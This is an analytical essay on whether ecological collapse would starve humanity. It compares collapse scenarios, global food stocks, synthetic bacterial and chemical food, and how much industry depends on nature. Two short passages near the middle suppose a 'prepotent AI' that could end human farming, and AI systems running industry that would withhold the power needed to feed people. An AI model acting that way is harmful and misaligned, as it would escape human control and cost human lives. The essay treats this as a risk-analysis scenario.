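Soil supplies nearly all of people's calories, far more than the other services do, so whether an ecological collapse would starve humanity depends on how far the collapse goes. It also depends on what "starve humanity" means. In a *famine*, hunger and the diseases that follow it kill many people in one or more regions. A *collapse of civilisation* ends government, long-distance trade and city life across most of the world, but some people survive, whereas *extinction* means that everyone dies.

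Writers often offer evidence for one of these outcomes as if it supported another. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) warns that several of the world's major ecosystems, including forests and reefs, could collapse, meaning that they would change irreversibly and stop providing their main services. It lists famine among the possible results, but it gives no death toll and does not forecast the end of civilisation or of the human species. Resilience's *The British government recognizes ecological degradation as a national security threat* (2026) nevertheless describes the assessment as warning of "the likely collapse of civilisation".

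Five imagined losses, each ecologically deeper than the last, help to keep the outcomes apart.

### Present decline, continued

In the mildest case, the damage continues much as it does now. Earth scientists track it with nine *planetary boundaries*, estimated safe limits for processes such as warming, fertiliser run-off and species loss. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) counts seven of the nine as breached and reports early warning signs of tipping points, beyond which a change keeps going by itself. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that all seven breaches are at their highest recorded levels and that only the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate change,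 damage to the biosphere, nutrient pollution and synthetic chemicals in the high-risk zone, and land use, fresh water and ocean acidification at increasing risk.

Crossing a planetary boundary is a reason for caution, but nobody knows whether going slightly past it would cause disaster. The original boundary for biodiversity was the loss of 0.001% of species a year. Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, found little evidence that this figure marks a threshold, and couldn't imagine what data would show where any threshold lies.

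Human welfare has also risen while ecosystems declined. The UK government cites an average fall of 73% in monitored wildlife populations between 1970 and 2020. Over the same period, the number of people doubled and their life expectancy rose by about 15 years. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010) weighed four explanations for this in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*: researchers have measured welfare wrongly, welfare depends mainly on food production (which has grown), technology has made people less dependent on nature, or the harm is still to come. They rejected the first and found the other three likely, according to *Researchers analyze 'the environmentalist's paradox'* (2010).

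The paradox is good evidence against the idea that each loss in nature brings a matching loss for people. It is weaker evidence about the future, because one explanation that hasn't been ruled out is that the harm to people comes later. It also covers only losses of the size that people have already lived through.

Ecological damage already kills people. Smith and colleagues estimate that a shortage of pollinators causes 427,000 deaths a year, one of the few figures available. Deaths from floods, disease and poor soils would add to that. A total of hundreds of thousands to a few million deaths a year seems a reasonable guess, spread over decades and mostly among the poor.

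### Failures in several regions

The UK government identified six regions whose ecosystems matter most to Britain: the Amazon, the Congo Basin, the reefs and mangroves of South East Asia, the Himalayas, and the northern forests of Russia and of Canada. It sees a "realistic possibility" (about 40% to just under 50%) that the reefs, the Himalayas and the northern forests will start to collapse from 2030, and the rainforests and mangroves from 2050. It has low confidence in the dates for the rainforests and northern forests, and medium confidence in the others.

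Most of these collapses would be slow once they began. Reefs could go in ten years, but the Amazon would take 50 to 100 years to turn into dry savannah, and the change in the Himalayas could take 50 to 1,000. The Amazon may be fairly close to its threshold, which the assessment puts at 20–25% deforestation combined with warming and fires. People have already cleared 17%. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water reefs are already passing their tipping point. Between January 2023 and September 2025, heat severe enough to cause bleaching affected about 84% of the world's reef area, We Don't Have Time reports.

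The loss of a distant forest threatens food supplies mainly by changing rainfall, which can happen over an area much larger than the forest. Trade then spreads the harm to other countries. In 2010, heat, drought and fire destroyed 17% of Russia's wheat harvest, and Russia banned wheat exports. Prices rose sharply around the world, food bank use increased in Britain, and poverty and unrest grew in Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique. During the food crisis of 2007–08, unrest broke out in 61 countries and violent rioting in 23, according to International Food Policy Research Institute figures cited in Tzachor's *Down the Hunger Spiral*. Drought in the Horn of Africa in 2011 led to more than 250,000 deaths in Somalia alone.

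Suppose harvests fail in several grain regions at once and the world loses a tenth of its cereals. That would be 300 million of the roughly 3 billion tonnes grown each year, enough to meet the energy needs of about 1.3 billion people for a year. But livestock eat more than three times that amount. If farmers slaughtered enough animals early and governments kept trade open, almost nobody would have to starve. In practice, wealthy buyers would go on feeding animals and exporters would close their borders, as Russia did. Deaths could therefore range from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions, mostly within a year or two of the failed harvests. This range is a guess, and it is wide more because of politics than ecology.

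Britain would be exposed too. It imports 40% of its food, and on current diets it has too little land to feed both its people and its livestock. But the assessment is deliberately a "reasonable worst case". *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, cites a minister who describes the assessment as a planning tool and "not a prediction". The briefing adds that the assessment is not comparable to a peer-reviewed international one. It also relays a report in *The Times* that a longer internal version of the assessment raised the possibility of nuclear war between Asian powers. The government has declined to discuss that report. A nuclear war could kill far more people than the food shortage that provoked it, but it could also destroy many power plants.

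### No animal pollinators

In Smith and colleagues' model, losing all animal pollinators causes about 1.42 million extra deaths a year. This is far below the toll implied by the popular saying, attributed to Einstein without evidence, that humanity would have four years to live once the bees were gone.

If all pollinators disappeared, some harvests would shrink in the first season, but deaths would build up slowly because diet-related diseases take years to kill. Families who live by selling fruit could go hungry sooner. The number of deaths from ecological loss depends mostly on what happens to cereals and root crops, so a few bad cereal harvests in a row could kill more people than the permanent loss of all pollinators, even though losing pollinators would change the living world far more.

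### No microbes

Gilbert and Neufeld (2014), in *Life in a World without Microbes*, considered what would happen if microbes vanished overnight, starting with the effect on individual animals. George Nuttall and Hans Thierfelder kept a guinea pig alive without microbes ten years after Louis Pasteur predicted that no animal could live without them. James Reyniers later bred germ-free rats and chickens. Such animals have enlarged guts and weak immune systems, but they can live out their lives if chemists supply the nutrients that microbes normally make.

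In the first of two global scenarios, all bacteria disappear, along with archaea, which are similar single-celled organisms. Gilbert and Neufeld leave in place mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, and chloroplasts, the parts that capture sunlight. Both descend from bacteria, and without them most plants and animals would die within a minute.

At first, most people would notice little, since they could still digest their food. Dairies, cattle farms and sewage works would be in the news within a day or two, but people would take nearly a week to realise what had happened. Cows, sheep and goats would get almost nothing from grass, because they rely on bacteria in their stomachs to break down its cellulose.

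The larger problem would be that plants no longer got nitrogen from bacteria. Gilbert and Neufeld, following an earlier answer by the biologist David Lipson, suggest that most of the world's photosynthesis would stop within a year unless people intervened. People could make and spread far more synthetic fertiliser, which would last longer than it does today because the bacteria that turn it back into nitrogen gas would be gone. At sea, more than half of all phytoplankton (drifting organisms that photosynthesise) need vitamin B12 from bacteria. Phosphorus would also sink into the sediment with dead organisms and stay there, leaving the ocean almost barren, possibly within decades.

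Gilbert and Neufeld predict that society would collapse completely within about a year, as food supplies failed. A long period of starvation, disease and civil war would then kill most people.

The second scenario also removes viruses, fungi, algae and other microscopic organisms. Colds and malaria would vanish, but almost nothing would rot. Waste and dead plants would pile up without releasing their nutrients, and living plants would run out of nitrogen and die. Small groups of people might survive for decades or even centuries, though the long-term survival of most complex life would be doubtful.

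These dates are not based on a model. A year seems too short for the first scenario, because fungi would still release nitrogen from dead matter in a form that plants can use, but it is more plausible for the second. Crops would also fare better than wild plants at first, since factories already supply roughly half of the nitrogen that farmland receives, and people could feed themselves without fertilising forests. But chemical companies would have to expand production while sanitation, dairy farming and much of the meat supply were failing. The predicted social collapse is therefore more plausible than its exact timing.

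Fertiliser plants take about 150 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from the air, which holds roughly 4,000 trillion tonnes. At that rate the nitrogen would last more than 20 million years, so the worry in Gilbert and Neufeld's essay that fertiliser production might eventually use it up is unfounded.

### No photosynthesis

In the most extreme case, every plant, alga and photosynthetic microbe stops growing. Food would then run out much sooner than oxygen, because the air holds a very large stock of oxygen.

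Just before new harvests come in, the world has roughly 900 million tonnes of cereals in store. A kilogram of grain contains about 3,400 kilocalories, and relief agencies plan on 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. For eight billion people, the sum is:

days of food = (900 billion kg × 3,400 kcal) ÷ (8 billion people × 2,100 kcal per day) ≈ 180 days

The world's livestock weigh around 600 million tonnes. If half of that is edible, at 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, they would add about five weeks of food, if people slaughtered the animals before they ate the grain. Sugar, oil and household stores would add a little more. If the plants died just after the main northern harvest, grain stores would be much fuller, and careful rationing might make the food last a year and a half.

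This assumes food would be shared equally, which nobody would expect. China holds about half of the world's grain stocks. The grain outside China would feed everyone else for less than four months, and importing countries with small reserves would run out first. Many people would probably be starving within weeks of the disaster, long before the world's supply ran out.

Dividing food unequally would also slow extinction. The grain and meat that would feed eight billion people for seven months would feed 80 million for about 60 years, if they could keep it from spoiling. Dry grain can last for decades in cold, sealed stores. Whoever controlled those stores would have a long time to find food that doesn't come from plants.

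The table sets the five cases side by side. Its death tolls are rough, and the entries on civilisation and extinction are judgements.

| What is lost | Likely extra deaths | Speed | End of civilisation? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present decline continues | Hundreds of thousands to a few million a year | Decades | Unlikely | No |
| Several regional ecosystems | Hundreds of thousands to tens of millions per crisis | A year or two after harvests fail | Possible, mainly through war | Very unlikely |
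| All animal pollinators | About 1.4 million a year, plus some hunger | Years | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| All microbes | Billions | Months to years | Very likely | Possible, over decades or centuries |
| All photosynthesis | Nearly everyone | Mostly within two years | Almost certain | Likely, unless survivors can make food without plants |

### The sceptics' case

Kareiva and Carranza, two environmental scientists, asked which planetary boundaries could lead to an "existential" disaster, by which they mean the end of civilisation as we know it, whether regionally or globally. That is much less severe than extinction, but they still found six boundaries unlikely to lead to it: nitrogen, phosphorus, biodiversity, land use, airborne particles and chemical pollution.

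In small experiments, plots with fewer species grow less, but Kareiva and Carranza argue that this effect is far from catastrophic. The number of species in any one place often stays about the same, because newcomers replace the ones that vanish. They can imagine the world losing half its species, but they can't identify a mechanism by which this would end civilisation. They concede that losing 90% might be apocalyptic, but nobody forecasts it. Pollution seems unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale because its victims notice it. After the London smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, Britain quickly passed controls.

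*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, an essay by the conservation group EcoResilience Initiative on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and estimates how many species people need. By its count, each basic service takes between one and 20 species, which comes to roughly 90 to 160 for each type of habitat. Multiplying by 85 to 500 habitat types gives about 7,500 to 81,500 species, less than 1% of those alive today.

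The calculation is a useful reminder of how much duplication nature contains. It can't establish a safe minimum, because nobody has tested whether such a short list would work, and the author admits leaving out the species that support the ones on it. A species can also stop providing a service long before it goes extinct. For example, cod still live in the north-west Atlantic, but the cod fishery there collapsed in the early 1990s.

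#### Fertiliser instead of soil

EcoResilience Initiative also argues that modern farming does not need topsoil, since farmers could use fertiliser, irrigation and lime on depleted land indefinitely. The evidence partly supports this. At Rothamsted in England, researchers have grown wheat on the same field since 1843, and for most of that time the plots given only mineral fertiliser yielded about as much as those given manure. Evan Thaler and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about a third of the farmland in the American Corn Belt had lost its topsoil, cutting the region's yields by only about 6%.

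But the Rothamsted field, though short of organic matter, still has its topsoil. Much of the Corn Belt has deep subsoil that holds water and lets roots through. Where a thin soil lies over rock, fertiliser cannot sustain crops once the soil has gone. Irrigation can make up for soil that dries out quickly, but most of the world's cropland is not irrigated. "Indefinitely" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may be right for some of the best land.

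Some of the essay's figures are also too optimistic. It gives half the world's soil a lifespan of 1,000 years or more, while Evans and colleagues found a median of 491 years for thinning soils under conventional farming. It puts the efficiency loss from making nitrogen fertiliser with solar power at 1%, but splitting water for hydrogen typically wastes a quarter or more of the electricity. Neither error changes the answer about sudden famine, because soil erosion is slow and fertiliser made with electricity would still work.

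Farmers who replace natural fertility with fertiliser need factories, mines and open ports every year. The UK government notes that Britain depends partly on imported nitrogen and phosphorus, and that China and Morocco dominate phosphorus production. Fertiliser can keep poor or eroded soil productive while civilisation lasts, but farmers could not rely on it in a crisis that stopped trade.

#### Whether collapses spread

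The sceptics' other main argument is that local devastation seldom spreads. EcoResilience Initiative points to volcanic eruptions, mountaintop mining and the American military's use of the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam. In each case, neighbouring ecosystems survived, and the damaged land tended to recover within 40 to 80 years. But that recovery depended on seeds and animals from the neighbouring ecosystems, and a worldwide loss would leave none to supply them.

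The essay's example of the Netherlands, which is rich despite having only about 15% of its biodiversity left, has a similar weakness. The Dutch import large amounts of animal feed grown abroad, which the world as a whole can't do.

### The case for a mortal danger

Kareiva and Carranza only partly agree with the sceptics. They regard three boundaries as existential risks: climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification. People respond to a food shortage by growing more food, but the harm from carbon dioxide arrives long after the emissions, so people feel less urgency to cut them. Some of the changes also reinforce themselves. Warmer soils release more carbon dioxide, which warms them further. Where plants die, the paler ground reflects more sunlight, which reduces rainfall and kills more plants. Kareiva and Carranza worry most about undiscovered feedbacks and separate stresses that occur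 together. In India in 2012, for example, a heatwave increased the use of air conditioning and irrigation pumps, and the power cut that followed left more than 600 million people without electricity.

All three boundaries have now been crossed, with ocean acidification passing its limit in 2025. This strengthens the warning, though of the three only climate change is in the high-risk zone. The disasters Kareiva and Carranza describe would result from shortages of food and water and the conflicts that follow. They call the probability of an apocalypse "vanishingly small", and their fear for civilisation depends on science having missed something.

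In *8 Billion Will Die!*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2025) argues that eight billion people are driving a sixth mass extinction that would leave no room for "even 10 humans" if it ran its full course. He would prefer 10–100 million people living as hunter-gatherers for a million years to 10 billion lasting for another century or so. Falling birth rates could bring the numbers down without any early deaths.

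Fossils lend this view some support. Each of the five great mass extinctions removed roughly three quarters of species or more. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kg survived, and adult humans weigh more than that. But people, unlike those animals, can store grain, catch fish from boats and move crops to better climates. A species that causes a mass extinction could also survive it, and Murphy gives no model or sequence of events that would kill the last ten people.

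Murphy's argument is also weakened because farming, fishing and burning fuel cause most of the present damage, and all three would shrink if billions of people died. A human-driven collapse would therefore slow considerably before it threatened the last survivors. Warming and other slow changes could continue for centuries, so the survivors wouldn't be guaranteed safety. But Murphy himself estimates that the Earth could support 10 million hunter-gatherers, about one in 800 of the people alive today, for a million years.

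### A collapse that needs a cause

Present evidence places the world between the first and second cases, with some reefs already failing and several larger ecosystems at risk. Famine is possible at this level of loss, and a breakdown of civilisation can't be ruled out. Premise 1 becomes convincing only in the last two cases, when the microbes or the plants stop working. No assessment forecasts either case.

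EcoResilience Initiative suggests that a war, a bioweapon or extreme climate change could destroy 99% of species, and that any of these would be a worse catastrophe than the ecological collapse that followed. The asymmetry claim also depends on a cause, which must be able to stop harvests across the world and keep doing damage after most people are dead. A prepotent AI, as Critch and Krueger define it, could in principle do both, because the end of human farming and industry would not necessarily stop it. But it would have to disable photosynthesis or soil life over most of the planet without also disabling the power plants and factories that kept it running.

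## Whether industry could feed people without farms or wild nature

Premise 2 is that once harvests failed, people could not replace their food in time. Food is mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which industry can take from air, water and fuel. Engineers can turn these elements into something digestible by feeding hydrogen or natural gas to bacteria, or by chemistry alone, but this takes a lot of energy. Nearly all published estimates assume that power stations, pipelines and factories survive the disaster and that people still run them.

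### Bacteria fed on hydrogen

Some bacteria build their cells out of carbon dioxide, much as plants do, but they get their energy by combining hydrogen with oxygen, so they don't need light. García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues (2021), in *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation*, worked out how factories could use these bacteria to make food if a disaster blocked the sun for several years.

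An electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Other equipment captures carbon dioxide from the air, or a pipe brings it from a factory chimney. The gases go into a tank of water and bacteria, along with minerals and ammonia. The bacteria can take their nitrogen directly from the ammonia, so no crop is needed. Once the cells make up 1–3% of the liquid, operators heat it briefly to break down some unwanted compounds, spin out most of the water and dry the rest into a powder that is 50–80% protein. A plant making 274 tonnes of powder a day would use 108 tonnes of hydrogen and 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

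Making a kilogram of the powder takes 37.8 kilowatt-hours, nearly two thirds of it for splitting water. That kilogram contains about 6 kilowatt-hours of food energy. García Martínez and colleagues estimate the efficiency at 16.5%, or 19.4% if another industry supplies the carbon dioxide.

Leger, Matassa and colleagues got a similar result by a different calculation in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (2021). By their figures, splitting water stores 70% of the electricity's energy in hydrogen, the bacteria keep 32% of that in their cells, and supporting equipment uses about a third of the plant's electricity. About 15% of the plant's electricity therefore ends up as energy in the cells (0.70 × 0.32 × 0.67). The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Silvio Matassa worked on both.

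Leger and colleagues also compared solar-powered bacteria with crops. Real solar farms turn only about 5% of the sunlight falling on their land into electricity, because of dirt, heat and the gaps between panels. Even so, a sunny hectare could yield 15 tonnes of bacterial protein a year, enough for more than 500 people, while a hectare of soybeans meets the protein needs of about 40. The advantage in calories is much smaller. The bacterial protein contains enough energy for roughly 80 people, against 34 for an average hectare of maize. The calorie advantage is smaller partly because the estimate excludes the fats and carbohydrates in the cells, which people would also eat in a famine.

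### Bacteria fed on natural gas

Other bacteria, common in swamps, live on methane, the main component of natural gas. Methane gives them both energy and carbon, so a factory doesn't need equipment to split water or capture carbon dioxide. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which operators feed methane, pure oxygen, ammonia and minerals into a tank, which needs careful control because methane and oxygen can explode. The bacteria produce about 0.8 grams of cells for each gram of methane they consume. The operators then remove the water, break the cells open to make them easier to digest, and dry them.

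Making all of humanity's calories this way would take up to 97% of the world's gas production and a quarter of the electricity it used when the study was written. Making only the protein would take much less. The gas that oil companies burn off, vent or pump back underground could supply 56% to 100% of the methane needed for everyone's protein.

The figures for the United States look far better. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, imagined that every crop died at once and nobody could fish or trade, but American industry was otherwise undamaged. Feeding the whole country on gas-fed bacteria would take about 16% of its gas and 6% of its electricity. The world figure is much higher because Americans produce more than five times the world average of gas per person. Gas is finite, but Richards estimates that American gas could feed the present population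 for over five centuries.

### Fats and sugars from chemistry

Fat is the easiest food to make without any living thing. A factory turns coal, gas or carbon dioxide into a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen. A catalyst joins these into long chains of wax, oxygen converts the wax into fatty acids, and three fatty acids attach to each glycerol molecule to make fat. German chemists made margarine from coal during the Second World War, and some soldiers reportedly ate up to 700 kilocalories of it a day.

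Richards estimates that 7% of American gas would be enough to make fat with as many calories as the whole country eats. The bottleneck is glycerol, which American manufacturers get from biodiesel production and therefore from crops. They could make it from propylene, a petroleum product, but would first have to build the factories and roughly double the country's chlorine output.

Sugars are harder to make because many biological molecules come in mirror-image forms, and the body can use only some of them. Four of the carbon atoms in glucose can each hold their attachments in two arrangements, so a reaction that produced these arrangements at random would make the right molecule one time in 16. Enzymes can pick out the right form, but living cells make the enzymes. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide. Synthetic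 fats and hydrogen-fed bacteria did best, with efficiencies above 10%, while synthetic carbohydrates seemed unlikely ever to compete on price.

If dead trees were still usable, people could get sugar from wood instead. Richards estimates that converted breweries, ethanol plants and paper mills could make enough sugar in a year to match 52% of American calories. However, people couldn't safely eat that much sugar, and some mills might be impossible to convert. The sugar would add perhaps three months to the country's food supply.

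### The electricity needed to feed everyone

Eight billion people eating 2,100 kilocalories a day use energy at a rate of:

8 billion × 2,100 kcal × 4,184 joules per kcal ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.81 terawatts

Dividing by the efficiency of hydrogen-fed bacteria gives the power their factories would need:

0.81 terawatts ÷ 0.165 ≈ 4.9 terawatts

The world now generates about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.6 terawatts. Feeding everyone would therefore take about a third more electricity than the world generates, or over 50% more if people wasted 12% of the food. García Martínez and colleagues gave a figure of 215%, but they compared the need with an older and much lower figure for electricity use.

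Over a quarter of the 4.9 terawatts is heat, mostly for drying the powder and capturing carbon dioxide, and burning fuel could supply it. The rest, about 3.6 terawatts, is electricity, so people would need a second power system as large as today's to keep the first for everything else. Making only the world's protein would take 0.76 to 1.21 terawatts, or 21–33% of today's electricity output.

These amounts are enormous, but no physical limit rules them out. At the efficiency Leger and colleagues use for solar farms in sunny places, generating 4.9 terawatts would take about 500,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Spain and equal to around 3% of the world's cropland. Growing crops under lamps would take far more electricity. Richards found that feeding Americans that way would take almost seven times the country's electricity, before counting any losses.

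Materials are a less serious obstacle than they first appear. The equipment for splitting water would need about 600 tonnes of platinum, which mines produce in three years, if it used $8 of metal per kilowatt at $1,500 an ounce. García Martínez and colleagues used those inputs but reported nearly 600,000 tonnes, several times the world's reserves, so they seem to have confused kilograms with tonnes. The bacteria would also need 3.7 times the present output of magnesium sulphate. Seawater contains plenty of magnesium, but industry would have to build the plants to extract it.

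### What factories make now

Current production is tiny. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, grows hydrogen-fed bacteria in a factory built to make about 160 tonnes of powder a year, enough calories for around 1,100 people. The European Food Safety Authority gave the product, Solein, a positive safety opinion in November 2026 (Haslam, 2026, *Protein made from 'thin air' receives positive EFSA safety opinion*). The company plans a larger plant, Factory 02, and has secured €77.8 million of Finnish public money towards it (FoodBev Media, *Solar Foods secures €77.8m public funding package to advance commercial-scale Solein production*). It still has to raise the rest of the money and make the final decision to build, according to a notice from Agronomics, one of its investors (*Solar Foods receive EFSA positive opinion*).

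Gas-fed bacteria are further along, mostly as fish feed. A plant in Chongqing, China, was built to make 20,000 tonnes a year. Synthetic fat has reached the luxury market. Gastropod's *Yes, You Really Can Make Food From Thin Air* reported that the public could at the time try fat from the American company Savor only by pre-ordering limited-edition bonbons. Another approach turns carbon dioxide into acetate, a compound found in vinegar, and feeds it to microbes. Northwestern Engineering's *Sargent, Northwestern Part of Global Consortium to Develop Food Production* (2025) reported that an international group working on this was still planning prototype foods.

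Bacterial food has been made on a larger scale before. Imperial Chemical Industries ran a British factory that could make up to 75,000 tonnes a year from methanol, and some Soviet factories each made around 100,000 tonnes a year from petroleum wax. Soya was cheaper, which is a good reason not to build such factories in normal times, but its price wouldn't matter if the crop had died. Feeding the world would take about 13,000 factories the size of the Soviet ones.

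### Building the plants before the food runs out

In their study of natural gas, García Martínez and colleagues estimate that one large plant would normally take 87 weeks to build, or 27 if builders worked around the clock. They assume that the world could redirect $489 billion a year to building such plants, about what the chemical, power, paper and drinks industries and similar businesses invest now. After one year the new plants would supply about 2% of humanity's calories and 7–11% of its protein. They would supply all its protein after 2.5 to 4.5 years, and all its calories after about ten.

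The estimate depends mostly on that budget. The construction industry as a whole spends about $12 trillion a year, and if all of it could build food factories, in the same model they would be feeding everyone in just over a year. But road builders can't necessarily make or install sterile steel tanks, and they would need training during a famine.

Richards gives some reason to think even the slower schedule is optimistic. Synonym Bio, a company that helps to finance and develop such factories, asked American manufacturers how long they would take to deliver the main equipment. Based on their answers, a first plant would take almost 50 months and a copy about 42. Aggressive shortcuts might reduce these to 29 and 22 months. García Martínez and colleagues allow only about 13 months for a plant to reach full production.

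The United States might just manage it. Careful rationing could make American food last 21 or 22 months if the crops died in September, before the main harvest, or almost 70 months if they died in December. Few other countries store so much per person, and world stocks at their lowest would last only about seven months.

A sudden, total loss of harvests would therefore kill most people before factories could feed them, so premise 2 is true in that case. Premise 2 is much weaker as a claim about extinction. Two per cent of the world's calories would feed 160 million people, and a small population could live on stored grain for years while it built more plants, if it still had the engineers and suppliers. Premise 2 also fails if the collapse is slow enough. A society that saw its soils failing over 30 years would have time to build everything in these estimates, although it might not choose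 to pay for it until it was too late.

### Whether people could live on it

Bacteria contain a lot of DNA and RNA, nucleic acids that the human body breaks down into uric acid. Too much uric acid causes gout and kidney stones. García Martínez and colleagues put the safe limit at 4 grams of nucleic acid a day, the amount in just 234 kilocalories of untreated bacteria. Heating the cells to 60–70 °C activates enzymes that break down the RNA, and factories already use a similar treatment for Quorn, a meat substitute made from fungus.

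The next problem is that the powder contains too much protein to be a person's only food. Someone who got all 2,100 kilocalories a day from it would eat about 260 grams of protein, which would supply around half of their energy, and people tend to fall ill when protein supplies much more than a third. García Martínez and colleagues think nobody is likely to survive on gas-fed bacteria alone, and recommend building only enough factories to cover people's protein needs. Synthetic fat and wood sugar could supply much of the rest of their energy, and Richards suggests that breeders could find strains of bacteria with more fat.

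The powder has plenty of B vitamins and iron, but people would need vitamin C from elsewhere. Factories make the vitamin from glucose, which now comes mainly from maize and other crops, so they would have to switch to sugar from wood or another source. Ten milligrams a day prevents scurvy, so eight billion people would need about 29,000 tonnes a year, well below what factories already produce.

Nobody has tested a fully industrial diet over a period of years. FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods receives positive EFSA scientific opinion for novel air protein ingredient* reports that the European opinion found Solein safe under the proposed conditions of use. That finding concerns Solein as an ingredient and doesn't show that people could live on it.

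### Food that is still alive

Bacteria are part of the biosphere, so people who ate them would still depend on living things, but only on a few species in steel tanks. Those species could survive the loss of every forest and field. Cultures also recover quickly from a disaster. *Navigating adoption barriers for microbial proteins in future food* reports doubling times of hours. At four hours per doubling, one gram of cells could in principle become a tonne in less than four days, so a frozen vial would be enough to restart a factory.

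A virus or a stray microbe could still ruin a tank, so a factory would need clean backups in several places. If all microbes vanished, as in Gilbert and Neufeld's thought experiment, the bacterial food would disappear too. Synthetic fat would remain, but fat alone can't keep a person alive.

### A difference of degree

People need certain molecules, which nourish them equally well whether they come from a field or a factory. Working ecosystems are only the usual source. If synthetic food works at scale, human dependence on the biosphere is *contingent*, meaning that it holds with today's equipment and prices but could end. Industry's need for living inputs is also contingent, since it could pay for substitutes if it had the time. The asymmetry claim is then about a difference of degree, in how much each side would have to replace and how long that would take.

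A difference of degree can still determine whether people survive. If their food will last seven months and the building programme takes two years, they will starve even if the programme would eventually have succeeded.

Another reply, which is political and seems to me stronger, is that synthetic food would replace people's dependence on ecosystems with dependence on whoever runs the factories and the power supply. A farmer with seed, land and rain can eat without anyone's permission, but someone fed from a tank needs the owners of the tank, the power station and the ammonia plant to keep supplying them every day. People who rely on synthetic fertiliser are already partly in this position, though they still have fields and a choice of suppliers.

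Access to food would be unequal even if the owners meant well. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that a day's calories from gas-fed bacteria would retail for $1.19 to $2.03, which about 90% of people could afford on their present incomes. Some 800 million could not, and a disaster that ended farming would also end the incomes of hundreds of millions of farmers.

If AI systems controlled industry, with robots running the plants, people's survival would depend on the resources those systems devoted to keeping them alive. Feeding one person on hydrogen-fed bacteria takes about 600 watts, so one large power station could feed a million people, and a sealed shelter for a small group would need far less. Feeding all eight billion would take more power than all the world's generators now produce, and a system that placed no value on people would have other uses for that power.

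## How much mines, power plants and electronics need from ecosystems

An industry that used none of its power to feed people would still have to supply itself. Premise 3 is that such an industry needs few inputs from living systems and could replace them. The largest body of evidence on this comes from finance. Researchers built a database that rates how much each kind of business depends on nature, because banks and regulators wanted to know which businesses would be in trouble if nature declined.

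### How researchers made the ratings

Two United Nations environment bodies and the non-profit Global Canopy developed the database, called ENCORE (Exploring Natural Capital Opportunities, Risks and Exposure). Its 2024 version covers 271 economic activities and 25 ecosystem services (Bekker, Arriaga and colleagues, *ENCORE*, 2026). For each pairing, such as copper mining and pollination, the researchers judged whether the activity depends on the service and, if so, rated the dependence on a five-level scale from very low to very high.

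The 3,386 ratings of dependence are based on more than 1,600 academic papers, company reports and other publications. Two experts rated each link separately and then discussed any disagreements, and 78 outside reviewers checked the ratings for industries they knew.

About four fifths of those ratings come from expert judgement alone. The rest, which cover five of the services, combine a judgement about how easily a business could replace the service with figures such as the volume of water an activity uses for each euro of output. The literature is also much less detailed than the database. Just two papers support the claim that 98 kinds of office work depend on parks, trees and water to keep their surroundings cool.

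ENCORE is therefore a well-organised collection of informed opinion about businesses. The African Natural Capital Alliance's *Materiality of potential dependencies* gives criteria that seem to come from an earlier version of ENCORE. Under those criteria, a "very high" rating means that losing the ecosystem service would stop production and could ruin the company. But a company can go bankrupt paying for a substitute that works. Anyone running a mine to keep machines going, rather than to make a profit, might accept that cost.

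### Wheat, copper and solar power

The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's own research service. For Joint Research Centre's *The EU economy's dependency on nature* (2025), its economists turned ENCORE's ratings into numbers, from 0 for no link to 5 for very high. These are the scores of three activities on five services:

| Service | Growing wheat | Mining copper | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|
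| Biomass (plants and animals used as materials) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Soil quality | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pollination | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Water supply | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Global climate regulation | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Wilson and Postel-Vinay (2025) warn in *ENCORE Insights Country Dashboard Methodology* that the ratings can be compared between sectors on one service, but not between services. The copper column therefore does not show that water matters four times as much to a mine as biomass does. The rows, which compare sectors, show that copper mining and solar power score at or near zero on the three services that involve living materials or soil life, while wheat scores 4 or 5. On water and climate, they score about as high as wheat.

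Wheat is alive, so a farmer has to supply everything a plant needs, whereas copper ore is rock. A typical mine crushes the ore, mixes it with water and chemicals, and blows in air so that the copper minerals float off in a froth. This process needs a great deal of water but no soil bacteria. A solar panel needs even less, mainly light and occasional washing.

Solar power's rating of 5 for climate is harder to explain. The raters were probably thinking of clouds, dust and storms, which all affect solar farms. But panels lose only about 0.4% of their output for each degree they warm, so five degrees of warming would reduce output by around 2%. An investor may be right to treat the 5 as a warning, but it doesn't mean that panels would stop working.

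#### Electronics

The Joint Research Centre's table has no row for electronic components. The closest manufacturing rows are probably glass, ceramics and general chemicals, which all score 0 for biomass, soil quality and pollination, 3 for water supply and 1 for climate. "Computer and related activities", which covers software and data processing, has the same scores. Wilson and Postel-Vinay describe similar needs for a chip plant, and say that forests and wetlands store and clean its water and keep the rainfall steady.

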